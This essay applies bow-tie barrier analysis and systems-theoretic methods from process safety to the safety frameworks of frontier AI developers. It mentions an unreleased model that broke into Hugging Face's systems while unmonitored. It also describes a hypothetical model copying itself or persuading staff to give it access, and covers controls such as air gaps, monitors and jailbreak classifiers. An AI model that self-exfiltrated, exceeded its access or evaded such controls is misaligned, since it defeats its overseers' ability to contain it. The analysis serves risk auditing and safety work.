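# Auditing frontier AI safety frameworks for threat pathways with no barrier

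## Barriers, threat pathways and the promises in AI safety frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from those models. At least a dozen AI companies have written such frameworks since 2023, and California and the European Union have turned parts of them into legal duties. Barrier analysis is an older practice from chemical plants, refineries and offshore platforms, in which engineers list the ways a disaster could happen and ask which working safeguard would stop each one. Applying it to AI safety frameworks would mean looking for routes to catastrophe that no safeguard covers. There is disagreement about whether it can find them systematically.

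### The vocabulary of barriers

In a tank at a petrol depot, for example, the petrol is the *hazard*, the thing that can do harm. The *top event* is the moment the operators lose control of the hazard, which here is when petrol runs over the rim. The overflow becomes a disaster if the petrol reaches a river, or if the vapour drifts to a spark and explodes. A *threat pathway* is one causal route from an initial cause, through the top event, to one such disaster.

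A *barrier* is a safeguard that can by itself stop a pathway or limit the harm. Preventive barriers act before the top event. One example is a switch near the top of the tank that shuts the inlet valve when petrol touches it. Mitigative barriers act afterwards, like the bund, a wall around the tank that holds whatever spills. An alarm can't stop a spill unless an operator hears it and closes a valve, so the alarm, the operator and the valve count together as one barrier.

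Engineers draw all this as a *bow tie*, with the top event as the knot in the middle. Causes are in a column on the left, each with a line to the knot, and consequences are in a column on the right, each with a line from it. Barriers sit on these lines, preventive ones to the left of the knot and mitigative ones to the right. Many drawings also mark *degradation factors*, the conditions that weaken a barrier, such as a switch going untested for years.

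What the drawing adds to a plain list of safeguards is their position. Suppose the depot can fill its tank from a pipeline or, through a second inlet, from road tankers, and suppose the switch shuts only the pipeline valve. Two causes and two outcomes make four pathways:

| Cause | Outcome | Preventive barrier | Mitigative barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline delivers too much | Petrol reaches the river | Switch | Bund |
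| Pipeline delivers too much | Vapour explodes | Switch | None: the bund holds liquid, not vapour |
| Road tanker delivers too much | Petrol reaches the river | None | Bund |
| Road tanker delivers too much | Vapour explodes | None | None |

An inspector working from a list of the depot's safeguards would find two, both in good order. Only someone who follows each line from end to end would notice that the last line has no safeguard, which makes it a *pathway with no barrier*. The term also covers a pathway whose safeguards exist on paper but would not work as barriers.

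*Defence in depth* means putting several barriers on the same pathway, so that no single failure lets the disaster through. Its best-known illustration is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, presented in the 1990s. Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses. Some holes open when a front-line worker makes a mistake. Others come from decisions that designers or managers made years before, and have no effect until something triggers them. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when they briefly line up through every slice. The model shows why organisations with many defences still have accidents, and why blaming the last person to make a mistake explains so little.

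AI developers use the term "defense in depth" themselves. The version history of Anthropic's framework (Anthropic, 2026) retains an October 2024 plan for "defense-in-depth" with four layers: access controls based on the user's identity, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of answers afterwards, and detection of new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its restrictions) with a rapid response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". But the usual cheese diagram shows only one pathway, drawn as an arrow through the slices, while the depot above has four. Anthropic's four layers all cover the pathway from an outside user to the company's product. A thief who copied the model and ran it on other computers would bypass all of them, which is why developers also promise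 security measures.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of a frontier AI safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic released the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

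A framework usually starts from a few risk domains. METR found that the most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Coverage beyond these varies a good deal. Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

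Within each domain, the developer sets *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks had them. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

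The safeguards come in two main kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever steals them has the model. Deployment measures restrict what users can get the model to do. METR found deployment measures in all twelve frameworks and weight security in eleven. Promises to stop were rarer, with nine companies giving conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve frameworks included some form of governance, such as an internal officer, a board or an outside reviewer who checks that the company follows its policy, and all had a procedure for revising that policy.

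In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls, restricted the model's network access, and set monitors to read its reasoning and interrupt risky actions. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, OpenAI's first at that level.

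### How the form has changed since 2023

The early frameworks were built around the promise that if a model reaches a given ability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place or will stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels.

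Anthropic gave up that unconditional form in February 2026 with version 3.0, arguing that one developer's restraint cannot make an industry safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, in effect since July 8. Its core is a table of four thresholds: production of known chemical or biological weapons, production of novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, one column lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other lists what it recommends for the industry as a whole and "cannot commit to following" on its own. Much of the detail has moved to other documents. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models and their safeguards every three to six months. A separate Roadmap lists safety goals, which the company does not regard as hard commitments.

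Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, is the latest of the four editions listed on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*. It keeps the older "Critical Capability Levels" and adds a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for significant but less than severe risks. It also lets the company wait until a model reaches a level before choosing specific safeguards in light of the threats at that time. This makes the text harder to audit, because an auditor cannot place a safeguard on a threat pathway before the company has chosen it.

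OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of April 15, 2025, is the company's own policy, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal obligations. When it released the second document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the first the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said on August 18 that the Preparedness Framework no longer fits the systems it is building and that it was writing a new one. Version 2 appears to be the newest text, and OpenAI's September announcement about Astra still linked to it.

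### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies in full to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, secures unreleased model weights and handles risk from its own internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Because the act lets developers set their own thresholds and then holds them to what they wrote, a developer may leave a pathway it never considered without a barrier and not break any promise in its framework.

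In the European Union, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2, 2025. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs its safety chapter must write a framework and, under a clause that METR quotes, define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be based on model capabilities, though they may also include other measures, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The Code also asks for risk scenarios, which are closer to threat pathways than the tiers are. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on August 2, 2026.

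A company's best-known safety framework is not always the document it uses to comply with the law. OpenAI uses its governance framework for both regimes, and that framework defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. An auditor has to read both kinds of document to know what a company has promised and which promises a regulator can enforce.

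### Thresholds in rows, disasters along pathways

Most frameworks, and both legal regimes, organise safeguards by level of capability, whereas a barrier audit organises them by pathway. Even a developer that starts from pathways can end up organising its safeguards by level. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each critical level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. This is a sensible way to decide when to worry, but the safeguards are then attached to the level, so the reader can no longer see which safeguard applies to which pathway.

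Anthropic's table offers an example. The row on known biological weapons recommends a strong argument that users will not become much more dangerous through the company's products or stolen weights. Malicious employees, and internal tools that are less restricted than the products, appear in a different row, the one on automated research. A model can cross the first threshold without crossing the second, so an employee might be able to use an internal copy to build a biological weapon before the second row applies. For the first row, the company plans to maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3, but according to Anthropic's version history, an amendment of May 2025 took sophisticated insiders out of the scope of the ASL-3 security standard. The pathway may still have a barrier, because the same history lists planned controls against insiders, including a rule that several people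 must authorise access to the weights. The table does not connect those controls to that pathway, so auditors would have to make the connection or report that they could not.

Google DeepMind's framework is similar. Its test of whether deployment safeguards have made misuse risk acceptable applies only to external deployment. For internal use, the framework relies on security around the weights. Internal use also carries risk. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. When a safeguard depends on a company's judgment of a model's capability, it will be missing from the pathway if the company underestimates the model.

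Developers do consider some pathways. Meta built its thresholds from specific threat scenarios, such as a small group of low-skilled people carrying out complex laboratory work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section of "pathway-specific risk assessments" for misalignment. A later document about a particular model may therefore fill a gap in a framework, and part of the disagreement is over whether that is enough.

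Barrier analysts want each pathway drawn and each safeguard on it tested. In some cases they also want estimates of how often each safeguard fails, a method called layers of protection analysis. Systems-safety theorists think this focus on safeguards is mistaken, because many disasters happen while every safeguard works as designed. In these cases, someone gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, or never receives the information that would have shown it was unsafe. Many AI developers prefer to argue for the safety of each model separately, because they think nobody can specify the right barriers in advance for a technology that changes this fast.

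## The case for barrier analysis: checking every pathway for a working safeguard

Chemical engineers worked out how to draw threat pathways in the 1970s, but they took another forty years to write common rules for what may count as a barrier. Much of the barrier analysts' case depends on those rules.

### How the bow tie arose

The bow tie comes from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was rethinking plant safety after a 1974 explosion at another firm's works in Flixborough killed 28 people. In *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a colleague recalls David Gill presenting the technique on an ICI course in 1975. Other accounts, such as the British government news story *BowTie*, trace it to a 1979 lecture at the University of Queensland. Both versions probably go back to the same document. Gill's paper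 was in the 1979 notes for the ICI course, which the company released to staff at the university in 2007.

Few companies used bow tie diagrams before 1988, when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. According to The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that there was far too little understanding of hazards. Shell then made the bow tie its standard. Other firms followed, each with its own rules, and Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, judged that the results ranged in quality "from excellent to abysmal".

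*Bow Ties in Risk Management* is a 2018 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, a British professional body. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers created CCPS in 1985 after the disasters in Mexico City and Bhopal. CCPS calls the work a "concept book", its label for books on methods that industry has not yet reached consensus on, so the rules in it are well documented but not binding.

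### Drawing a bow tie

A bow tie is best drawn by a team, typically of engineers, operators and maintenance staff, using a large sheet of paper and sticky notes. Manton and colleagues recommend doing the work in a fixed order, which they illustrate with a petrol tank much like the one at the depot.

The team first names the hazard, including its scale and location. "Petrol" would be too vague, since storing petrol and driving it along a motorway call for different safeguards. The team then names the top event, the overflow. Next, it lists the worst credible consequences, assuming no mitigative barrier exists. It does this before listing the causes, because knowing how bad the outcome could be helps the team define the causes better.

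The causes, which engineers call threats, have the strictest rules. Each must be specific and enough to bring about the top event by itself if no barrier intervenes. In a bow tie about driving, "bad weather" is too broad because rain, fog and ice need different barriers. The threat should be "driving at speed" rather than "the brakes fail", because a car with broken brakes is harmless in a garage.

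In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a set of slides named after the book, Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues (2018) say that anyone who wants to list "human error" as a threat should ask which barrier the error would defeat. In an AI bow tie, "the filter misses a dangerous request" would likewise be a barrier failure, and the threat would be a person trying to get weapon instructions out of the model. A diagram that starts from the filter leaves that person out, so reviewers are unlikely to consider what else the person might try.

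The team then places barriers on each line, in the order they would act. It adds degradation factors last, on side branches that lead to individual barriers. For instance, an operator may not respond to an alarm because nobody taught her what it means. Training goes on that side branch as a *degradation control*, a measure that helps keep a barrier working. After the workshop, someone checks the drawing against the site's maintenance records and makes sure each barrier has an owner, one person on the site who is responsible for it.

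### What counts as a barrier

A drilling contractor once produced a bow tie diagram for oil well control with 20 preventive barriers and 32 mitigative ones. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) reprint it as a warning in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper with the same title as the book. Its makers had included everything connected with the top event, and a manager who sees 52 barriers may believe that an accident cannot happen. With proper rules, Johnson and colleagues expect one to five barriers on each line from a threat.

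The rules are that a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable.

- *Effective* means that a preventive barrier can completely stop the threat on its own. It has to be big enough, strong enough and fast enough. A mitigative barrier only has to reduce the harm substantially, and sometimes teams accept less. Manton and colleagues mention a water curtain against ammonia leaks that might cover half the wind directions and cut the impact by 70%.
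- *Independent* means, in the CCPS and Energy Institute glossary, that no significant common failure would degrade two or more barriers on a pathway at once. The barrier must also be independent of the threat itself.
- *Auditable* means that there is a performance standard for the barrier and a way to check that it meets it.

Active barriers, which have to respond to a problem, must also be able to *detect* it, *decide* what to do and *act*. A machine or a person can do each step. Passive barriers, such as the bund, work simply by being there.

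| Entry on the drawing | Detects | Decides | Acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level switch wired to the inlet valve | Switch | Control logic | Valve | Barrier |
| Alarm, operator and valve together | Alarm | Operator | Operator closes valve | Barrier |
| Emergency valve alone | Nothing | Nothing | Valve | Part of a barrier |
| Operator training | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Degradation control |
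| AI filter that blocks dangerous requests | Filter | Filter's cut-off score | Refusal | Barrier, if it passes the other tests |
| Policy that bans weapons work | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | At best a degradation control |

Training usually does not count as a barrier because it cannot stop an overflow by itself. It makes the operator more likely to respond well, but someone or something still has to notice the rising petrol and close the valve. The same is true of competence schemes, audits, maintenance programmes and written procedures. Johnson and colleagues regard all of these as vital, since barriers decay without them. But counting them as barriers would count the operator twice, once for closing the valve and again for knowing how. Good intentions do not count for the same reason, and they are also hard to audit.

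These rules also shorten the lists of safeguards in AI safety frameworks. Anthropic's October 2024 plan has four layers. Real-time classifiers and access controls that turn away unverified users count as barriers because they can detect, decide and act. Slower monitoring, done after the answers have gone out, is a barrier only if somebody cuts the user off before he has what he needs. Rapid response to new jailbreaks mainly repairs the classifiers, so it is a degradation control. A strict analyst would therefore count two or three barriers on that pathway, before checking whether they are independent. The boards and safety officers who oversee the frameworks would go on the side branches.

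### Multiplying the failures

A bow tie shows which barriers stand on a pathway, but not whether they are enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* lists this among the limits of the technique. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which CCPS set out in a book in 2001, answers the question with arithmetic. Analysts take one pair of cause and consequence at a time, estimate each quantity to the nearest power of ten, and compare the result with the company's target, as CEP's *LOPA*, a short guide for engineers, explains. The formula is

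f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

where f is how often per year the consequence happens, f₀ is how often the initiating event happens, and each PFD is one barrier's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, gives typical values of 0.01 for an automatic control loop and 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm.

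Imagine a better-equipped depot where the pipeline delivers too much petrol about once in ten years, so f₀ is 0.1. It has three barriers. A depot operator can respond to a high-level alarm (PFD 0.1), a controller at the pipeline company can see the level on a screen and stop the pump (0.1), and an automatic system can shut the inlet (0.01). Then

f = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year,

or one overflow in 100,000 years. If that is also the company's target, the depot passes.

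Now suppose an auditor finds that the alarm and the controller's screen get their readings from the same gauge. If the gauge sticks, both people are blind. The two barriers are not independent, so the auditor strikes one out:

f = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year.

The depot now misses its target by a factor of ten, although its equipment hasn't changed. The first calculation was wrong because multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent, as the consultancy Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* explains. To meet the target, the depot could fit a separate gauge or make the automatic shut-off ten times more reliable. IEC 61511, the international standard for such automatic systems in process plants, grades them by "safety integrity level", and each level is roughly ten times more reliable than the one below. Manton and colleagues caution that a barrier on a bow tie may not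 meet the full IEC 61511 criteria for a protection layer, so a safeguard can belong on the diagram but not count in the calculation.

By the same formula, if a pathway has no barrier to reduce the frequency, the disaster happens as often as its initiating event. At the depot that would be once in ten years, or 10,000 times the target frequency.

A pathway with no barrier can contribute far more risk than all the others combined. Any one of the threats on a bow tie can cause the top event, so for rare events their frequencies add up. Suppose ten pathways lead to the same disaster, each with an initiating event once in ten years. Nine have barriers that reduce the frequency of disaster to 0.00001 a year each, and the tenth has none. The total is 0.10009 a year, nearly all of it from the tenth. Adding another barrier with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 to each of the nine would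 lower the total by less than a tenth of one percent, whereas adding one to the tenth would lower it by about 90%. This is the best argument for checking the pathways one by one, because a developer that keeps improving safeguards where it already has some may barely reduce the overall risk.

Nobody has comparable numbers for frontier AI. Oil and gas companies have pooled failure records for safety equipment since 1981, in a handbook that Wen describes, but no such handbook exists for classifiers that block jailbreaks. An AI developer using the formula today would mostly be guessing at the inputs. But the conclusion about the tenth pathway depends very little on the exact figures, and holds whenever the barriers on the other pathways are somewhat effective and the threats are about equally frequent.

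### Four ways to have no barrier

A missing barrier is easy to see on a bow-tie diagram, where it leaves an empty line, but harder to spot in a written policy. It helps to distinguish four ways a policy can leave a pathway without a barrier, because they need different repairs.

The plainest gap is a pathway with no safeguard listed. A 2019 article by David Hatch, Paul McCulloch and Ian Travers in CEP, the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, includes a sample worksheet for a chemical reactor. One row describes the supply tank running empty and the reactor exploding, and lists the safeguards as "None shown". The AI counterpart is a pathway that a framework never mentions. Meta's framework, for example, did not include a model pursuing its own goals unless it caused harm in one of the three areas covered.

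A safeguard may also be only a plan. The same worksheet lists a low-level alarm and an automatic trip as actions for the plant to consider, but neither makes the reactor safer until someone installs it. Process engineers don't always distinguish planned safeguards from working ones. Hatch and colleagues define safeguards as "existing or planned" measures, so an auditor has to ask when each one was or will be in place. AI frameworks contain many plans, such as the goals in Anthropic's Roadmap and the safeguards that Google DeepMind has yet to choose.

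Developers can fairly reply that a safeguard against an ability no model yet has can wait. Barrier analysts can accept this if the promise to add safeguards later itself works as a barrier, with tests that detect the new ability, managers who decide in time, and safeguards that are ready before anyone can misuse the model. OpenAI's pause over Astra came close to this. Detection failed with the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated the model.

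In other cases the safeguard exists but fails a validity test. The standard example is training listed as a barrier. Failures are harder to spot when a safeguard is valid on one pathway but useless on another, as many are. For example, a filter on a company's product does not prevent the misuse of stolen weights. An auditor therefore has to repeat the tests on every pathway where the safeguard appears.

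Finally, the safeguard may belong to someone who has not agreed to provide it. If the depot counts on the pipeline company to stop the pump, the pipeline company needs to know that and accept it. None of the three tests requires consent, but the rule that every barrier has an owner comes close. An AI developer might count on firms that make DNA to order to refuse a dangerous sequence, or on a government to catch the buyer. These barriers could be better than any the developer has, but the developer cannot test them, and their owners can withdraw them without telling the developer. The industry-wide column in Anthropic's framework has the same problem, because it describes safeguards that would depend partly on competitors who have not promised to provide them.

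Depending on the case, the repair is to find a safeguard, build the planned one, redesign or replace the invalid one, or get an agreement. An auditor who reported only "no barrier" would leave the developer to work out which repair was needed.

### Proposals for frontier AI

Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended bow tie analysis to AI developers in July 2023, two months before Anthropic released the first safety framework. Their paper, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries, starting from IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment methods.

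In the first, the top event is a model copying itself during or just after training. The causes are that the model has access to the training software or to spare hardware, or that it persuades people to give it access. The preventive controls are an air gap, which keeps the computers off any outside network, and a rule that several people must approve access. The possible consequences are that the off switch does not work on the copies, nobody knows whether all of them have been found, and the event goes unnoticed. Koessler and Schuett list physical access controls, automatic detection of copies and incident response plans to limit these consequences.

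This example is an illustration and the controls are untested, but the rules above can be applied to it. The air gap is a good barrier against a model that tries to use outside hardware, but a poor one if the model uses spare hardware inside the gap. The approval rule helps if the model has persuaded one employee, but less if it has persuaded a team. An incident response plan cannot start until somebody notices the copying, so the plan and the detector count as one barrier.

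The second example concerns users who get around the usage limits on a model's programming interface. They might open several accounts, steal other customers' access keys, or use one key on many devices. Koessler and Schuett suggest authentication, limits by internet address and limits on the number of devices per key. The device limit does not stop a user with several accounts. If users still succeed, they may train a rival model on the outputs. The controls against that are automatic alerts for unusual use, human review and account suspension. A barrier analyst would count these three controls as one safeguard, because the alerts detect the unusual use, the reviewers decide how to respond and the suspension carries out that decision.

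Others have proposed the bow tie for AI. Koessler and Schuett cite an earlier bow tie by Chin (2022), which mapped controls on the deployment of a harmful AI system. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, include it among the classical tools they adapt to advanced AI. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and they want developers to draw each pathway and estimate its likelihood and severity.

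Koessler and Schuett warn that some bow tie diagrams would need strong protection because an attacker could use them. Any audit of published frameworks would have this problem, since a diagram of a pathway with no barrier would show an attacker which pathway to use. The developer and its auditors would have to keep the full diagram private and publish a summary at most.

### Where the causes come from

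Barrier analysts acknowledge that a bow tie is better at recording known causes than at discovering new ones. The CCPS and Energy Institute book states that bow tie analysis is not a method for identifying hazards, and Koessler and Schuett note that it often makes existing knowledge explicit without generating new knowledge. This limits its use for finding forgotten pathways, because a threat that nobody thought of does not appear on the diagram, so an auditor cannot see that it lacks a barrier.

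They answer that another method supplies the causes. In chemical plants this is usually a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, which ICI devised in the 1960s. A team takes each part of the design and combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature. The team must ask what could cause each combination and what would follow, even when it sounds absurd, like "reverse flow" in a pipe with a pump on it. This makes the team consider events they would not have listed from memory.

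Hatch and colleagues show how HAZOP and bow tie diagrams fit together, using a worksheet for pumping acid from one vessel to another. Most rows list alarms and procedures, so the process looks well protected, but redrawing the worksheet as a bow tie shows many barriers on the left and very few on the right. One pathway on the left also has no safeguard. If the pump stops while the control valve is open, gas can flow backwards and escape into the air, and the listed safeguard is that the operator closes the valve first. In the next row, the same gas escapes because the valve leaks. That row lists no safeguard, and closing the valve would not help. HAZOP identified this pathway, and the bow tie makes the missing barrier easy to see.

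HAZOP is slow, and the first study in Australia, at an ICI factory near Sydney in 1976, took two days a week for nine months. IChemE also describes a plastics plant that ICI Australia built from a purchased design after about a year of HAZOP. It started up without process problems. An American company that bought the same design and skipped the study reportedly started 18 months late and had great difficulty making a saleable product. This comparison covers only two plants, relies on the recollections of people from the side that did well, and concerns start-up problems rather than disasters. Still, it suggests that HAZOP finds faults that competent designers miss.

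Guide words are harder to apply to AI because they need a design to work on. A chemical plant has drawings that show every pipe and its intended flow, but a trained model has no equivalent. The organisation around the model does have intended behaviour to examine, including who can reach the weights, which models run under monitoring, and what a tool may connect to. Combining "no" with "monitoring" gives a model running unwatched inside the company, which is what happened before the Hugging Face break-in. That combination is easy to pick out in hindsight, but the same exercise would also produce hundreds of others that point to no real threat.

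Finding causes with a checklist takes less work. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risk sources for general-purpose AI that developers can go through. It describes the catalogue as a starting point and warns against treating it as exhaustive. Published scenarios are of limited help. Touzet and colleagues found that they tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain between hazard and harm.

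Fault trees work in the other direction. The analyst starts from the top event and asks what could have caused it, joining causes with OR where any one is enough and with AND where several must coincide. The AND matters because HAZOP teams usually record one cause at a time. HAZOP does not readily expose incidents with several coincident causes, which Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory called a major disadvantage in a 2005 review cited by Hatch and colleagues. In 2017, Barrett and Baum drew fault trees for a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Koessler and Schuett doubt that such trees are enough on their own, because an AI catastrophe could grow out of interactions between technical, economic and political events without any single part failing.

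## The case for systems analysis: hazards that arise when no safeguard has failed

A chemical reactor in England once vented its contents into the air although nothing in it was broken. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser that removed heat. If a fault appeared anywhere in the plant, it was programmed to sound an alarm and leave every valve as it was. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it sounded the alarm and left the water running slowly. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped.

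The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz published the case in 1982. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, uses it to argue against the idea that accidents come from broken parts. Leveson and Stephanopoulos point out in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (2014) that more reliable parts would not have helped, because each part did what its specification required.

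The accident happened because the rule about leaving the valves alone stopped the cooling from increasing. A bow tie diagram of this reactor could easily have looked complete anyway. An analyst might have drawn the cooling system as a barrier against overheating and the rule as a barrier against equipment faults, and both would probably have passed the usual tests.

### What a chain of events leaves out

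Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) starts from the way engineers usually explain accidents, as a chain of events with barriers between them. In one example, moisture corrodes a pressurised tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can break the chain by coating the metal, making it thicker, lowering the pressure as the tank ages or putting up a mesh screen. This approach works well for physical failures, but the chain leaves out the manager who keeps the old tank at full pressure to save money, or a change to the plant that puts people to work beside it.

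The person drawing the chain of events also decides where it starts, and that choice affects what gets fixed. In 1972 a cargo door came open on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, started the chain with the baggage handler who had closed the door, so it looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing doors shut. Two years later the same thing happened to a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

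A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is a harder case for barrier analysts. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a plant with the standard barriers, including alarms, pressure relief valves and a flare for burning off gas. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that had not reacted with the catalyst in the original tests. The catalyst's makeup had since changed, but nobody had repeated the tests. This time the two reacted and gave off gas. When liquid rose too high in a connected vessel, an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep the liquid out, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was climbing and thought the restart was going slowly, so they added heat. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices,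 and the reactor exploded.

Someone auditing Moerdijk one pathway at a time would have approved the automatic system, since it did stop liquid from reaching the flare. The three tests for a valid barrier do not cover whether the barrier makes another pathway worse. The relief devices were too small for this reaction and so failed the test of effectiveness, as barrier analysts can point out, but everyone at the plant believed the reaction was impossible, so it would not have been on the diagram.

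### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative, set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), treats safety as a matter of control. A safe system stays within certain constraints, and accidents happen when nothing enforces them. Control Global's *Lessons from Texas City*, a trade report on her argument, gives the constraint for the English reactor: water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst is added. The computer had no rule enforcing this.

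A *controller* is whatever enforces a constraint, whether a computer, an operator, a manager or a regulator. Leveson and Stephanopoulos list four things that every controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how the system behaves, and a way to find out what state it is in. Barrier analysts already ask for something close to three of these when they require a barrier to detect, decide and act. They don't ask for the model, and in many of Leveson's cases the model was wrong. The Moerdijk operators could see the alarms and had the means to stop, but believed that alarms were normal during a restart. In 1987 the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed believing that a crewman had shut the bow doors. He could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them, and the ferry capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people.

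Systems analysis suits software, which rarely breaks the way a valve does. Leveson and Stephanopoulos criticise fault trees that include a box marked "Software Fails", because software involved in accidents has usually done exactly what its engineers wrote. AI models fit this pattern only partly, since nobody writes their behaviour line by line. But a model that does something dangerous hasn't broken down either, so an analyst who looks for a broken part will not find one.

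### STPA in four steps

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) turns Leveson's theory into a procedure with four steps. The English reactor is simple enough to show all of them.

The analysts begin with losses and hazards. A *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible want to avoid, such as injuries from escaping chemicals. In STPA a *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. (Barrier analysts use the word for the dangerous thing itself, such as the petrol in the tank.) The hazard here is catalyst in the reactor without enough cooling. Requiring the opposite gives the constraint about water and catalyst.

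Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. At the reactor, engineers write the computer's instructions, operators supervise the computer, and the computer sets the valves. Temperature readings and fault reports travel back up this structure. A full diagram would also include the plant's managers and the regulator.

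The analysts then take every command in the diagram and look for *unsafe control actions*, which are situations where the command, or its absence, would create a hazard. They check four possibilities each time. For the computer's command to leave every valve as it is, the results might be:

| Possibility | When it would be unsafe |
|---|---|
| The computer does not give the command | A sensor has failed, and the computer goes on adjusting valves from false readings |
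| The computer gives the command | Catalyst is in the reactor and the cooling water is still low |
| It gives the command at the wrong time | A false reading has already made the computer shut off the water |
| The command lasts too long | The fault was harmless, but the valves stay fixed while the reactor heats up |

Finally, they write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each of these could come about. The computer may have correct information and still give an unsafe command, because it has no instructions about catalyst. It may have wrong information, such as a false report of low oil. It may give the right command, but the valve may stick. Or the valve may open properly and the reactor still overheat, because the catalyst is more active than expected. A fault tree would already include the stuck valve, but Leveson thinks older methods overlook causes like the missing instruction. The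 fix for that would be to make the computer increase the water flow before it adds catalyst.

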